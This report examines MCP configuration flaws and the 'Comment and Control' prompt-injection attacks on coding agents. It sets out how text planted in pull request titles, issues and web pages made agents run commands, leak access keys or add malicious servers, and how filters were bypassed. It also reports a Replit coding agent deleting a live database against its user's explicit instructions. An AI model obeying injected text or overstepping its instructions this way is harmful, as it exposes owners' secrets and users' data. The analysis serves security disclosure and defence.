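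Other developers had seen the danger and added a filter. Flowise allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but one of the permitted programs could run any other command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that the researchers bypassed the filter in a single step.

A third way to attack is to plant instructions for a coding agent to read. In OX's test of the coding tool Windsurf, the user copied a harmless-looking prompt from an attacker's website, and the site served different text to Windsurf. Windsurf then added a malicious server to its settings file without showing the user the change, and the attacker's command ran immediately. The other coding agents OX tested required at least one click from the user.

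In the remaining family, Letta and DocsGPT, two platforms for building agents, offered only remote servers on their settings pages, but the software behind those pages still accepted local ones. An attacker could request a local server directly, and the developers may well not have realised that this option was available.

OX's publications are not entirely consistent. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* replaces the hidden option with malicious listings in MCP marketplaces. Nine of 11 marketplaces published a harmless server that OX had made to test their review processes. The same announcement lists Cursor with Windsurf under "zero-click" attacks, but later states that only Windsurf required no user action.

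### The figures and the CVE records

The headline figure of 150 million downloads seems to combine three packages. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own security tool, gives 73 million downloads for Anthropic's Python kit for MCP, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a total of 152 million. FastMCP depends on Anthropic's kit, so one installation can count twice. Developers and automated build systems also download the same package repeatedly. The figure shows how widely the code has spread, but it doesn't measure how many products let an outsider reach the configuration.

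The estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances has a weaker basis. OX found 7,374 servers on the public internet, less than 4% of the estimate, through Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, and extrapolated the rest. Some later accounts described the 200,000 as public servers, but OX did not find that many. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, considers the report worth reading but finds the technical result narrower than its headline suggests.

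The claim of at least ten CVE records is better supported. The table in OX's announcement lists ten products but only nine different identifiers, because it gives CVE-2026-33224 to both Bisheng and Jaaz. The advisory lists Jaaz under CVE-2026-30616 and adds records for Flowise and LangBot, which brings the total to twelve.

| Product | CVE record | How the command gets in | Status OX gives |
|---|---|---|---|
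| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Open settings | Reported |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Settings, after login | Patched |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Open settings | Reported |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Settings, after login | Not stated |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Open settings | Reported |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Settings, with open registration | Patched |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Network request | Reported |
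| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Open settings | Reported |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Past a filter | Warning added |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Past a filter | Not stated |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Planted instructions | Reported |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Hidden option | Patched |

OX's list includes no identifier for LangFlow or Letta, though OX ran commands on both. The advisory also names five earlier records that other researchers obtained for related flaws, including one in Cursor.

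OX has a commercial interest, as its announcement advertises new features in its products that detect risky local-mode configurations in customers' code. This is a reason to be careful with its estimates and with phrases like "mother of all", but the twelve product flaws are still real, and several of the companies fixed theirs.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's defence is publicly known mostly through OX. In the reply that OX published, Anthropic called the behaviour an explicit part of how local servers work and said "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". OX also reports that Anthropic considers input checking the developer's job. By 1 May Anthropic had made no public statement of its own, and VentureBeat treated "expected" as the only word the company had put on the record.

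The reasoning is that whoever can edit an MCP configuration already has authority to run commands on that machine. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* applies similar logic to the client and server in a local connection. It states that local mode "is not a sandbox" and that the kit does not protect either program from the other, because a malicious server is already running code and a malicious client already controls the server it started.

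In the LangFlow case, however, both programs may be free of malicious code, and the danger comes from a visitor who supplies the command. Anthropic's reasoning covers this only if the visitor counts as someone entitled to configure the machine. LangFlow treated visitors that way by leaving its settings open, which is LangFlow's mistake, as Anthropic's position implies.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) gives developers some specific duties. An application that offers one-click installation of a local server must show the user the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for approval. It should also run the server in a sandbox. These rules help a person installing a tool on her own laptop more than they help a company whose website accepts commands from visitors.

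Nine days after OX first made contact, Anthropic updated its security policy to say that developers should use STDIO adapters with caution. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the company also stressed that securing the code was the developers' responsibility. OX's researchers replied that the update "didn't fix anything", but Carter Rees, an AI executive at the firm Reputation, called it a meaningful step. The update is useful to a developer choosing the kit for the first time, but a developer who had built a product with it the year before had little reason to read the policy again.

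### What has changed since

The protocol had its largest revision on 28 July 2026. mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* groups more than 21 proposals into five areas, including stronger login rules and a design that no longer depends on sessions. None of the five limits the commands that local mode may start.

If anything, the revision gave developers more to do. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moved enforcement from the protocol to developers and the systems they run. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports a similar judgement from Akamai, another security vendor. Akamai says the revision removed some old risks, but that applications now hold data about work in progress that attackers might tamper with.

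The remit of Model Context Protocol's security group includes how applications can verify the programs they start, the isolation of local servers, and common security defaults for the software development kits. So the maintainers consider these reasonable things to work on, even if they don't accept that the current behaviour is a vulnerability.

### Whether one change upstream would help

Anthropic's best technical argument is that a general-purpose kit can't distinguish safe commands from dangerous ones. The kit receives each command as a string of text, with no indication of whether the developer wrote it or a stranger typed it into a web page. The same command to start Python might launch a calendar tool or a program that steals files. Even if the kit allowed only approved programs, an attacker could use one of them to do damage.

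OX's own results support this. OX proposed that the kits block high-risk programs by default, yet it had just defeated the command filters in Flowise and Upsonic. flyingpenguin draws the opposite lesson from Flowise, which did what Anthropic asks of developers and still got hacked. Command filters work badly whether the kit or the developer applies them. Anthropic is therefore right to doubt a filter in the kit, but its advice that developers check the input themselves is not much better if checking means filtering.

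Two of OX's other proposals avoid the problem. One is a manifest, a fixed list in which the developer defines each permitted server in advance. A customer could pick "calendar" from the list but could not supply a command, so the kit would not need to check whether commands are safe. The manifest would not help much against planted instructions if the agent could edit it, and products that let people add any server would lose that feature.

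The other proposal is to require developers to set a flag with an alarming name before the kit runs arbitrary commands. OX's Moshe Siman Tov Bustan told bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, that this would keep the protocol useful while blocking such commands by default. A flag wouldn't have protected LangFlow, whose developers wanted users to enter commands and would have switched it on. It might have protected Letta and DocsGPT, which did not offer local mode to customers and so had no obvious reason to set the flag. But if every ordinary local server needed the flag, it would lose much of its value, because developers would copy it from the first example they found.

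The main argument for fixing the flaw upstream is that so many developers repeat the same mistake. OX counts more than 200 affected open-source projects, and its researchers argue, "Developers are not security engineers." Rees told VentureBeat that when the same failure appears in so many independent products, it is no longer a developer mistake.

Large organisations also repeat each other's errors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports a different flaw that lets an attacker make an MCP server send requests to addresses it should not reach. According to the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, a French government agency and an Indonesian city each had to fix it. If Google's developers can miss this flaw, it isn't very realistic to expect every small team to get local mode right.

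A new version of the kit doesn't protect a product until the product's maker adopts it, and sometimes not even then, so OX goes too far when it promises that one upstream change would protect every product "instantly". On 20 October 2026 the MCP project published five security advisories for its TypeScript kit. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) explains that for three of them, the update has no effect until developers also change their own code or settings. One of these flaws could send one client's responses to another. None of the five flaws affected servers that run only in local mode.

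Still, an upstream change would reach far more products than a warning does, and 2026 was a fairly good time to make one. The Python and TypeScript kits were moving to new major versions, which Model Context Protocol describes as a breaking change for existing code. Developers who adopt them have to revise their programs anyway, so the maintainers could have included the upstream change in the same releases.

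### The precedent of PyYAML

Programmers have had this argument before, over PyYAML, a popular Python library for reading settings files. Its main function, `load`, could build any Python object a file described, so a malicious file could run code. This was deliberate. The manual warned developers not to use `load` on untrusted files and pointed them to a restricted function, `safe_load`. A developer who ignored the warning could therefore be seen as the one at fault.

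Many developers ignored it, presumably because `load` was the obvious name. In 2018 the maintainers released a version that made safe loading the default, then withdrew it. Version 5.1, in 2019, restricted the default and warned developers who hadn't chosen a loading method. The old behaviour remained available under a name containing "unsafe", much like the flag OX wants. Researchers still found ways to run code through the new default. Since version 6.0, in 2021, developers have had to choose a method every time they call `load`.

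The original behaviour is listed in the CVE catalogue as CVE-2017-18342, under PyYAML rather than the programs that misused it. An intended, documented design can therefore still be listed as a vulnerability in the library.

The comparison supports OX's position on warnings, since years of clear documentation failed, while changing the default at least made developers stop and choose. It is less helpful for deciding what the new default should be. Most people who read a settings file want only plain data, so a restricted `load` still met their needs. Everyone who uses MCP's local mode wants to start a program, and no version of that is harmless. A manifest comes closest, but it takes developers more work than changing a function name.

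### A defect in one product and accepted in another

It makes some sense that the twelve CVE records belong to products, because whether a call to the kit crosses a security boundary depends on where the kit is used. LiteLLM is a shared gateway to language models, and permission to add a tool to it shouldn't include control of the machine it runs on. OX showed that it did, and LiteLLM fixed the broken boundary. On Nora's own laptop, the same call to the same kit crosses no boundary as long as she wrote the command.

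Coding agents fall between these cases, and their makers decide by whether the user must approve the change. Windsurf received a CVE record because it changed its settings without asking. Cursor told OX that its behaviour was by design because the user must accept the edit. The makers of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, called the problem a known issue and did not plan to fix it soon. OX objects that users may not know what they are approving, and the MCP project's own rule about showing the exact command gives this objection some support.

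Some vendors declined to fix the flaw because the command runs inside a sandbox. OX Security concedes that the sandbox protects other users' data but notes that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or disguise his traffic. If the vendor runs the sandbox itself, it pays for most of that abuse. It is then accepting a risk in the ordinary sense, which is rare among the cases vendors describe as accepted risk.

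The labels can also overlap. The CVE catalogue lists Upsonic's behaviour as a vulnerability, but Upsonic responded with a warning about commands in local mode, which leaves the risk with its users.

### Who tells the end user

Anthropic's caution and LangChain's reply to OX both address developers. Neither company knows who uses the products other people build with its code, so only the maker of each product can realistically warn its users. HashiCorp, for example, tells customers in its *Security model for Vault MCP server* that flaws in the underlying AI models fall outside its threat model, and recommends running the server locally to limit its exposure. Running it locally can be safer for a firm whose own staff write the configuration. Among coding tools, OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that GitHub Copilot shows an explicit warning.

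Other makers were slow. OX reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January and got its first direct acknowledgement on 18 March. Letta fixed its own website, but OX lists every version of the open-source software as affected. People who run their own copy have no CVE identifier to look for, though they may have learned of the flaw from OX's announcement or news reports about it.

A company that used the kit directly is in a similar position. If it uses LiteLLM or Flowise, scanners can match its software against the record for that product, but OX lists no record for the kit's habit of running whatever command it receives. If Nora's vendor had built its own settings page on the kit and left it open to strangers, no scanner relying on these records would have alerted the vendor, and Nora would have had to depend on the vendor noticing the mistake itself.

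## Flaws that vendors paid for but did not announce

Anthropic, Google and GitHub each confirmed a flaw in their coding agents and paid the researcher who found it, but published nothing that a vulnerability scanner could match. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, had shown that strangers could make the agents give away access keys. He published the attack on 15 April 2026 and called it "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" servers that criminals use to steer hijacked computers. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University worked with him on the Google and GitHub agents.

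### How a comment reached the keys

On a public GitHub project, strangers can open an issue (a bug report or request), comment on one, or send a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, can start a job whenever someone does any of these. The job runs on a temporary machine, and the project's owner can give the job secrets, such as a key for a paid AI model or a token that allows changes to the project.

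If the owner puts an AI agent in the job, it reads strangers' text on a machine that holds the owner's keys. The agent can also post to the project's page, so an attacker can collect the stolen keys there without needing a server. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), ThreatCluster's repost of Guan's account, describes one attack on each product.

Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. It copied the title of each pull request into the agent's prompt, did not restrict the agent's tools, and gave it all the job's secrets. When Guan put instructions in a title, the agent ran commands and posted the keys as if they were a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action works on issues. Text planted in an issue and its comments, including a passage disguised as trusted content, made it publish its own key.

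GitHub's Copilot agent, which writes code for issues people assign to it, had better defences. GitHub hid secrets from the commands the agent ran, scanned its code for keys before the code left the machine, and blocked most internet addresses. Guan got past all three protections. A person had to assign the issue but couldn't see the hidden instructions, as in the IBM researchers' test of a similar assistant. The other two attacks didn't require anyone to ask the agent for anything, because the job started automatically when the text arrived.

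By default, GitHub limits the damage by withholding secrets from jobs started by pull requests from forks, which are outsiders' copies of a project. Some owners override this default, and a stranger can use Guan's attack on the Anthropic tool only against their projects. The default does not cover jobs started by issues or comments.

### Three rewards and no advisory

Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and paid him in November, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. None of the three vendors had published an advisory or a CVE record when Guan went public.

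| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | October 2025 | Before April 2026 | By March 2026 |
| Vendor's response | Confirmed | Confirmed | Closed as a known issue, then reopened |
| Severity | Critical, raised from 9.3 to 9.4 | Not stated | No significant risk, in GitHub's first reply |
| Reward | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Change made | One command blocked | Warnings added to the agent's instructions | None announced |
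| Public notice | Warning in the documentation | None | None |

Anthropic asked Guan whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, and raised the flaw's rating after learning that it could. The $100 reward looks very low for a flaw rated 9.4 out of 10. Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 offers the same sum for a report that leads only to a documentation change, although here Anthropic also changed the product. In its reply, Anthropic said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

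GitHub first told Guan that he had found "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk", and that its staff could not reproduce it. Guan replied with parts of GitHub's code, which contained a filter meant to keep these secrets from the agent. Having built that filter, GitHub could hardly call the exposure harmless. GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation" that it was exploring ways to restrict.

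Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google had added "guardrail prompts" but left the agent's tools unchanged. Google did not announce this fix, which affects only the model's tendency to obey injected instructions. Anthropic had blocked a single command. Guan expects the attack to work again with different wording, though he did not attempt a full bypass of the new version. He would rather vendors allow only the few tools a job needs, since an agent that reviews code may not need to run commands at all.

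### A warning in the documentation

Anthropic now states in its documentation that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is suitable only for trusted pull requests. It recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve jobs from outside contributors before they run. This setting makes owners much safer, but it also defeats part of the tool's purpose, because the pull requests that most need a security review come from strangers.

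The warning describes a general weakness. An advisory would have added that someone had made the attack work, which versions it worked on, and whether owners should replace their keys. Owners who installed the tool before the warning appeared had no particular reason to reread the documentation, much like the developers who had already built products on MCP when Anthropic revised its security policy.

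Microsoft found a related flaw two weeks after Guan's post. Claude Code's GitHub Action, a more general tool than Security Review, could leak a job's secrets. Anthropic had isolated the commands that the agent ran, but not the agent's separate tool for reading files. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it quickly, on 5 May, in Claude Code 2.1.128. Microsoft's post contains most of what an advisory would, including the affected product, the fixed version and advice for owners, but no reference to a CVE record.

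### Who decides on a CVE record

Numbering authorities are the organisations that may assign CVE identifiers. They take part voluntarily, and Computer Weekly counts 450 of them, including Google and Microsoft. Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). Guan reported his attack before then, when another authority would have had to assign any identifier for an Anthropic product, as GitHub has done for Claude Code.

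Since 2024 the CVE Program has applied the same rules to every kind of technology, so flaws in hosted services qualify for CVE identifiers. The programme's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) describe this as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!", but note that numbering authorities still decide which flaws to assign identifiers for. A record that covers only hosted services carries a tag saying so.

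Much of that discretion comes from the word "should", which the CVE Program defines as a recommendation. An authority should treat an insecure default setting as a vulnerability if attackers can exploit it directly or if it makes the product behave in surprising ways. It may decide otherwise when the setting is consistently well documented and widely known. It should not treat a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific fault. If the authority can't decide after an honest effort, it should assign an identifier so that people have a name for the problem.

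Under the CVE Program's rules (2022), a researcher who disagrees with a vendor's refusal to assign a CVE identifier must first appeal to the vendor and can then appeal to its root, the body that supervises it. MITRE, which also assigns identifiers as a last resort, can assign one after a valid dispute even if an authority in its hierarchy has refused. Once a flaw is public, the root must step in after any refusal, and 72 hours without a reply counts as a refusal. If the root finds that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must have another authority assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

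These appeals sometimes succeed. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a case in which one authority did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability, but a second authority disagreed and eventually published the record. Vendors can be suspicious of these appeals. A member of the team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who posts as bagder, described a reporter who went to MITRE after the team had decided that a flaw was not "CVE material". Another developer replied that "everyone wants a CVE on their CV!" Researchers do benefit from having records to their name, so some suspicion is justified when a researcher insists on one.

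In August 2026 the programme made two changes that would have helped someone in Guan's position before he published. If a vendor agrees that a flaw exists but declines to assign an identifier, the researcher can now ask an authority of last resort without opening a dispute. A vendor also loses its right to decide first if researchers can request an identifier only by accepting terms that restrict publication. Bounty programmes often impose such terms, so the second change could matter a good deal.

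### The three products under these rules

All three attacks exposed secret keys, which is a loss of confidentiality. They also broke at least an implicit policy, since no project owner intends to give strangers the keys. Refusing would therefore have required one of the exceptions.

Anthropic has a fairly good reason for not announcing the flaw. In the sample setup in its documentation, a pull request from a fork would start a job without any secrets, including the key that Claude needs to run. A stranger could attack only if the owner had chosen to give secrets to such jobs, and the CVE Program's rules advise against counting well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to the defaults as vulnerabilities. The programme gives similar guidance in its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. They should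 not assign an identifier if the only exposed installations are ones the maker doesn't support.

Anthropic's severity rating of 9.4 weakens this defence. The rules advise authorities to agree when a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, and it is hard for Anthropic to deny that a flaw it rated 9.4 is a vulnerability. The restriction to trusted pull requests also came after Guan's report, so it can't show that earlier users were outside the supported setup.

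Google's case for refusing is weaker because its agent reads issues and comments, which GitHub's default for forks doesn't cover. Guan's report showed that a job open to everyone held a key and could post it publicly, and Google could change that without touching the prompt. Google could say that no prompt will ever stop every injection, so getting past one is not a vulnerability, but that would be a fair reply only if the report had shown nothing more than new wording.

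GitHub can use the exception for imperfect detection to excuse its scanner, which looks for text that resembles a key and will always miss some keys. The filter, however, appears to have a specific fault, since it hid secrets from one part of the system and left them readable in another. Calling that fault a known limitation doesn't exempt it from getting an identifier, because authorities should assign one whether or not a fix exists.

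All three flaws probably qualified for an identifier, Google's most clearly. But the vendors broke no binding rule by staying silent, because the relevant provisions are only recommendations. After 15 April, anyone could have forced a decision by requesting an identifier and, if necessary, escalating to the root. Guan doesn't mention such a request in the post.

### Two later flaws that did get records

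Ten weeks after Guan's post, flaws in two closely related products had public vulnerability records. Google published the first on 24 April, in the advisory listed as GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which covers Gemini CLI and the same GitHub Action that Guan had attacked. When running unattended, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the folder it was working in. An outsider could get it to load malicious settings, which ran commands on the machine before the agent's sandbox had started (The Hacker News, 2026).

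The flaw had the maximum score of 10 but at first had no CVE identifier. Google reserved CVE-2026-12537 on 17 June and published its record, CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), a week later. The programme's 72-hour deadline for publishing a record starts only when an authority makes an identifier public, so an advisory without an identifier doesn't trigger it.

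The Claude Code flaw, CVE-2026-54316, involved the list of websites that the agent could visit without asking. The list included all of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. Planted instructions could therefore make the agent send data to an attacker's pages there in its web requests. No permission prompt appeared, and the user's own limits on the agent's tools had no effect. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) gives the flaw a medium score of 6.0 under CVSS 4.0, while Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* lists 9.1 under version 3.1.

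The security firm Novee had reported this flaw and was also credited on the Google one. Novee's work on Claude Code began much as Guan's had, with instructions in a GitHub issue that led the agent to run commands and expose credentials. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic issued several patches before the identifier appeared.

| Flaw | Score | What failed | CVE record |
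|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review, Guan | 9.4 | The agent had unrestricted tools and all the secrets | None at publication |
| Copilot agent, Guan | Not stated | A filter, a scanner and a firewall | None at publication |
| Claude Code's GitHub Action, Microsoft | Not stated | Isolation that left out one tool | None named |
| Claude Code, Novee | 6.0 or 9.1 | A permission prompt and the user's tool limits | 23 June 2026 |
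| Gemini CLI, Novee and another reporter | 10 | Trust in folders | 24 June 2026 |

Severity doesn't explain the difference, since a flaw rated 6.0 received a record and Anthropic's flaw rated 9.4 did not. Prompt injection doesn't explain it either, because the Claude Code flaw also depends on an attacker getting text into the model's input.

The two flaws with records are also alike in that a particular control failed, engineers fixed it, and users could compare their version number with the fixed one. Guan's attack on Security Review broke no such control, because Anthropic had placed no limits on the agent. As with the rule about permission prompts, this creates an odd incentive, because a product with fewer safeguards gives its vendor fewer defects to announce.

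This explanation is incomplete. GitHub's controls failed, yet it published no record. Microsoft's finding involved a broken control and a numbered fix, which should have made a record easy to write. Habit may explain some of this. Anthropic has published advisories for Claude Code since at least August 2025, but Security Review is a separate tool. Publicity may also have played a part, although Google's advisory followed Guan's post so quickly that its engineers had probably started on it earlier.

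### When the vendor can repair every copy

A vendor that runs an agent on its own servers can fix a flaw for every customer at once. Customers have no version to check and nothing to install, so an advisory would worry them without giving them anything to do. Security teams already receive far more notices than they can read, so it is reasonable to spare them the ones that require no action.

This reasoning fits the Copilot agent best of Guan's three cases, although GitHub had not announced a complete repair. It also fails to account for stolen keys, because repairing the server does not disable a key that an attacker has already copied. Only the project's owner can check for misuse and replace the key. Guan advises owners to check issues they have already assigned to Copilot for hidden text, but they will do this only if someone tells them about the attack. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE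 record even though it had repaired that flaw on its own servers.

The Anthropic and Google tools run inside the customer's own jobs. Anthropic's sample setup loads the latest code from the main branch every time, so owners who copied it received the fix without noticing. Other owners pin the tool to one exact version, which careful teams often do to keep altered code out of their jobs. A copy of Security Review pinned to a version from before the fix still allows the command that Anthropic blocked. Without an advisory, some of the more security-conscious owners are therefore the most likely to miss the fix.

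Anthropic has announced other flaws even when automatic updates had delivered the fix. In its notice for CVE-2026-54316, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594*, Anthropic says that users with automatic updates already have the fix and advises everyone else to update. The notice in GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), for an earlier Claude Code flaw, also mentions that automatic updates had delivered the fix.

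### When no version is safe

Vendors have a better case for silence when they have reduced a risk without removing it. A CVE record normally names a version that fixes the flaw. If Google published one for Guan's attack and listed the version with the new guardrail prompts as safe, owners would update, see the alert disappear and gain the false confidence that the April 2025 post on disclosure warned about. If Google named no safe version, scanners would show an alert that no update could clear, and people soon learn to ignore those. Publishing a separate record for every wording of the attack that succeeds would be even worse.

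These are real problems for a record about the model's tendency to obey, but not for one about combining secrets, powerful tools and strangers' text in one job, because an owner can change that combination. Microsoft recommends never giving an agent all three at once, which is close to Willison's warning about the lethal trifecta. An advisory could give that advice and leave the fixed-version field blank.

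The record for CVE-2026-12537 already works partly this way. Its remedy is to install the latest version and follow Google's guide on which folders and inputs to trust. By design, the update also broke some existing jobs, since their owners had to review them and configure trust themselves. Owners of pinned jobs need such instructions even more, because they have to decide whether to update, restrict the tools in the old version, or stop using the agent on outsiders' text.

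### When a notice could help attackers

Project owners usually store the settings for their GitHub jobs in the project itself, where anyone can read them if the project is public. An attacker who learned from an advisory that a tool leaks keys could search for projects that use it and attack them the same day, while owners would need days or weeks to react. A prompt injection may need only a paragraph of English, whereas with ordinary software the attacker would first have to work out how to exploit the flaw.

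This is a strong reason to wait until a repair exists and to leave the working text out of the notice afterwards, but it weakens with time. Anthropic paid Guan in November and still hadn't published an advisory in April. By then it had made its change in a public code repository, where an attacker could see which command it had blocked. Attackers have more reason to watch these repositories than most owners do, and an owner with a pinned version wouldn't receive the change.

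Attackers were also already interested. Microsoft began its research after seeing injection attempts in public projects that used several vendors' agents. Some of these attempts were hidden in the same way as Guan's text for Copilot. Once Guan had published, an official notice could give attackers very little beyond what was on his blog, but it would still have informed owners who had missed his post.

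Anthropic accepts this reasoning when it reports flaws to others. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629. It gives maintainers a period of confidentiality, then publishes the details. If another company's reviewing tool had leaked its customers' keys, Anthropic would have published the flaw under the same policy.

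## What happens to users who are not told

Suppose the company that makes Nora's assistant develops it in a public GitHub project. The developers use another vendor's AI agent to sort the issues that strangers open, and the job that runs the agent has a key for a paid AI model and a token that can change the code. In November, a stranger plants instructions in an issue, and the agent posts the key and the token on the project's page. A researcher reports the flaw to the agent's vendor the same month. The vendor fixes it in the next version but publishes nothing about it, and the developers keep running the old version.

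### A workflow that stays on an old version

These users have a good reason to stay on an old version. Their workflow, the file that tells GitHub which jobs to run, pins the agent to one exact state of its code, identified by a fingerprint called a commit hash. GitHub recommends this for third-party code because an attacker who breaks into the agent's repository can move a version label to a malicious copy, but can't realistically produce one with the same fingerprint.

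Without a published advisory, developers first lose an automatic alert. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for tracking the components a project uses, can warn the project when a new advisory enters GitHub's database, but without one it can't match the flaw to those components.

Users who are not told about a flaw also have no particular reason to upgrade. They have to review the changes before they trust a new version with the project's secrets, and a release that seems to contain only small improvements can wait. Teams that upgrade on a schedule will get the fix by chance, but upgrading does not protect a key that a thief has already copied.

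To find the theft, the developers would have to look at what the agent did that month, and the logs may already be gone. GitHub's *Configuring the retention period for checks, workflow runs, commit statuses, artifacts* says that GitHub deletes logs after 90 days by default. Only private projects can extend this, to at most 400 days, and the extension applies only to logs created after the change. If the developers first heard of the danger from Guan's post on 15 April, their oldest log would date from the middle of January. GitHub's record that a job ran used to last more than 400 days, but since 1 October 2026 it has had the same limit as the logs. GitHub doesn't list the agent's comments on the project's page among the things it deletes, so someone who knew what to look for might still find the stolen key there.

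Finally, the developers don't replace the key and the token. GitHub advises owners to replace any secret that has leaked into a log, and to replace all secrets periodically. A team that changed its keys every month would lock the thief out by Christmas, even without knowing about the theft. If nobody replaces the key, the thief can run up charges on the AI account until someone queries the bill. The token is more dangerous, because he could use it to add code to the assistant that Nora will install.

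Even with an advisory, these developers would have received no alert from Dependabot, which creates alerts only for components that a project identifies by version number. They had pinned theirs to a hash, following GitHub's strictest advice against tampering. They could still have found the advisory through the project's dependency list, where GitHub puts components with known advisories at the top, and it could have told them to check old comments and replace their keys. Teams that pin by version number would have received an alert if an advisory had been published.

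Attackers can now search for silent fixes very quickly. The bug bounty firm YesWeHack had a language model search the public code history of an ordinary program with a known login flaw. In about two minutes, the model found the change that fixed the flaw and wrote a working exploit. The change's description had mentioned only a minor technical case. YesWeHack already knew there was a flaw to look for, which makes the task much easier.

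### A hosted agent repaired overnight

Suppose instead that Nora's assistant runs entirely on its vendor's servers, and the vendor fixes a security flaw on Tuesday night. The fix protects Nora from attacks that use the flaw, but she can't learn whether one had already worked against her. Her chat history may not help, because a successful attack can leave the assistant's answers looking normal. The vendor may have a record of every web request the assistant made, but she can't see it.

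Nora needs to know if an attack reached her files, but she doesn't need a notice about every change to the assistant's defences. Whatever the law requires, only the vendor can check its records and notify the customers affected. When it learns of an attack that works, it can search those records for signs that anyone used the attack and write to the customers whose data was taken. If the records don't go back far enough to tell, it can tell customers that too.

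A CVE record is no substitute for notifying affected users. Customers can learn from Microsoft's record for EchoLeak that the flaw existed, but not whether an outsider read their files.

### Developers, companies, consumers and third parties

In the GitHub example, the theft starts with a few developers and may end with people who have never heard of them.

| Group | What it can lose | What it could do if told |
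|---|---|---|
| Developers | Access keys, control of their code | Update, search logs, replace keys |
| Companies | Customers' data, money spent with stolen keys | Restrict the agent, warn customers |
| Consumers | Private mail and files | Disconnect accounts, change passwords |
| Third parties | Anything they sent to the other three | Watch for fraud, stop sending files |

eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway to language models, that could let an intruder obtain a company's keys for several AI providers at once. The flaw is an ordinary SQL injection that requires no login, and attackers are already using it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, which many security teams use to decide what to patch first. CISA lists only flaws with a CVE identifier, so a flaw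 that a vendor fixed silently can't be listed even if criminals are exploiting it.

The third parties here are Nora's clients and everyone else who writes to her. The argument that users accept the risk by installing an agent doesn't apply to them, because they installed nothing. They may not know that software reads their letters, and they can't check its version or settings. A public advisory is also unlikely to reach them, so they depend on the agent's maker to tell the developers, the developers to tell Nora, and Nora to tell her clients. If the maker keeps quiet, nobody further down the chain hears anything.

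A few documented cases harmed people beyond the vendor and the researcher's own test. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 publicly reported events involving AI agents. In one, a research demonstration, attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. In another, somebody used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package. An attacker with a stolen token could get from the developers' GitHub page to Nora's laptop in a similar way.

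### Demonstrations and attacks seen in use

Most of the flaws that vendors and researchers argue about are known from demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues recorded separately how each event became public and whether it harmed a real party.

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure by a researcher | 199 | 2 |
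| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

AI agents have caused real losses. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. But a flaw made public through responsible disclosure almost never has a known victim. The registry classifies even EchoLeak as a demonstration, because no source documents harm to a customer.

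The 2 in 199 could mean that researchers are finding these flaws before criminals do, which is what disclosure programmes are for, or that there are victims whom nobody has connected with the flaws. The registry doesn't show which explanation is right, since it contains only what somebody published, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using its counts as failure rates.

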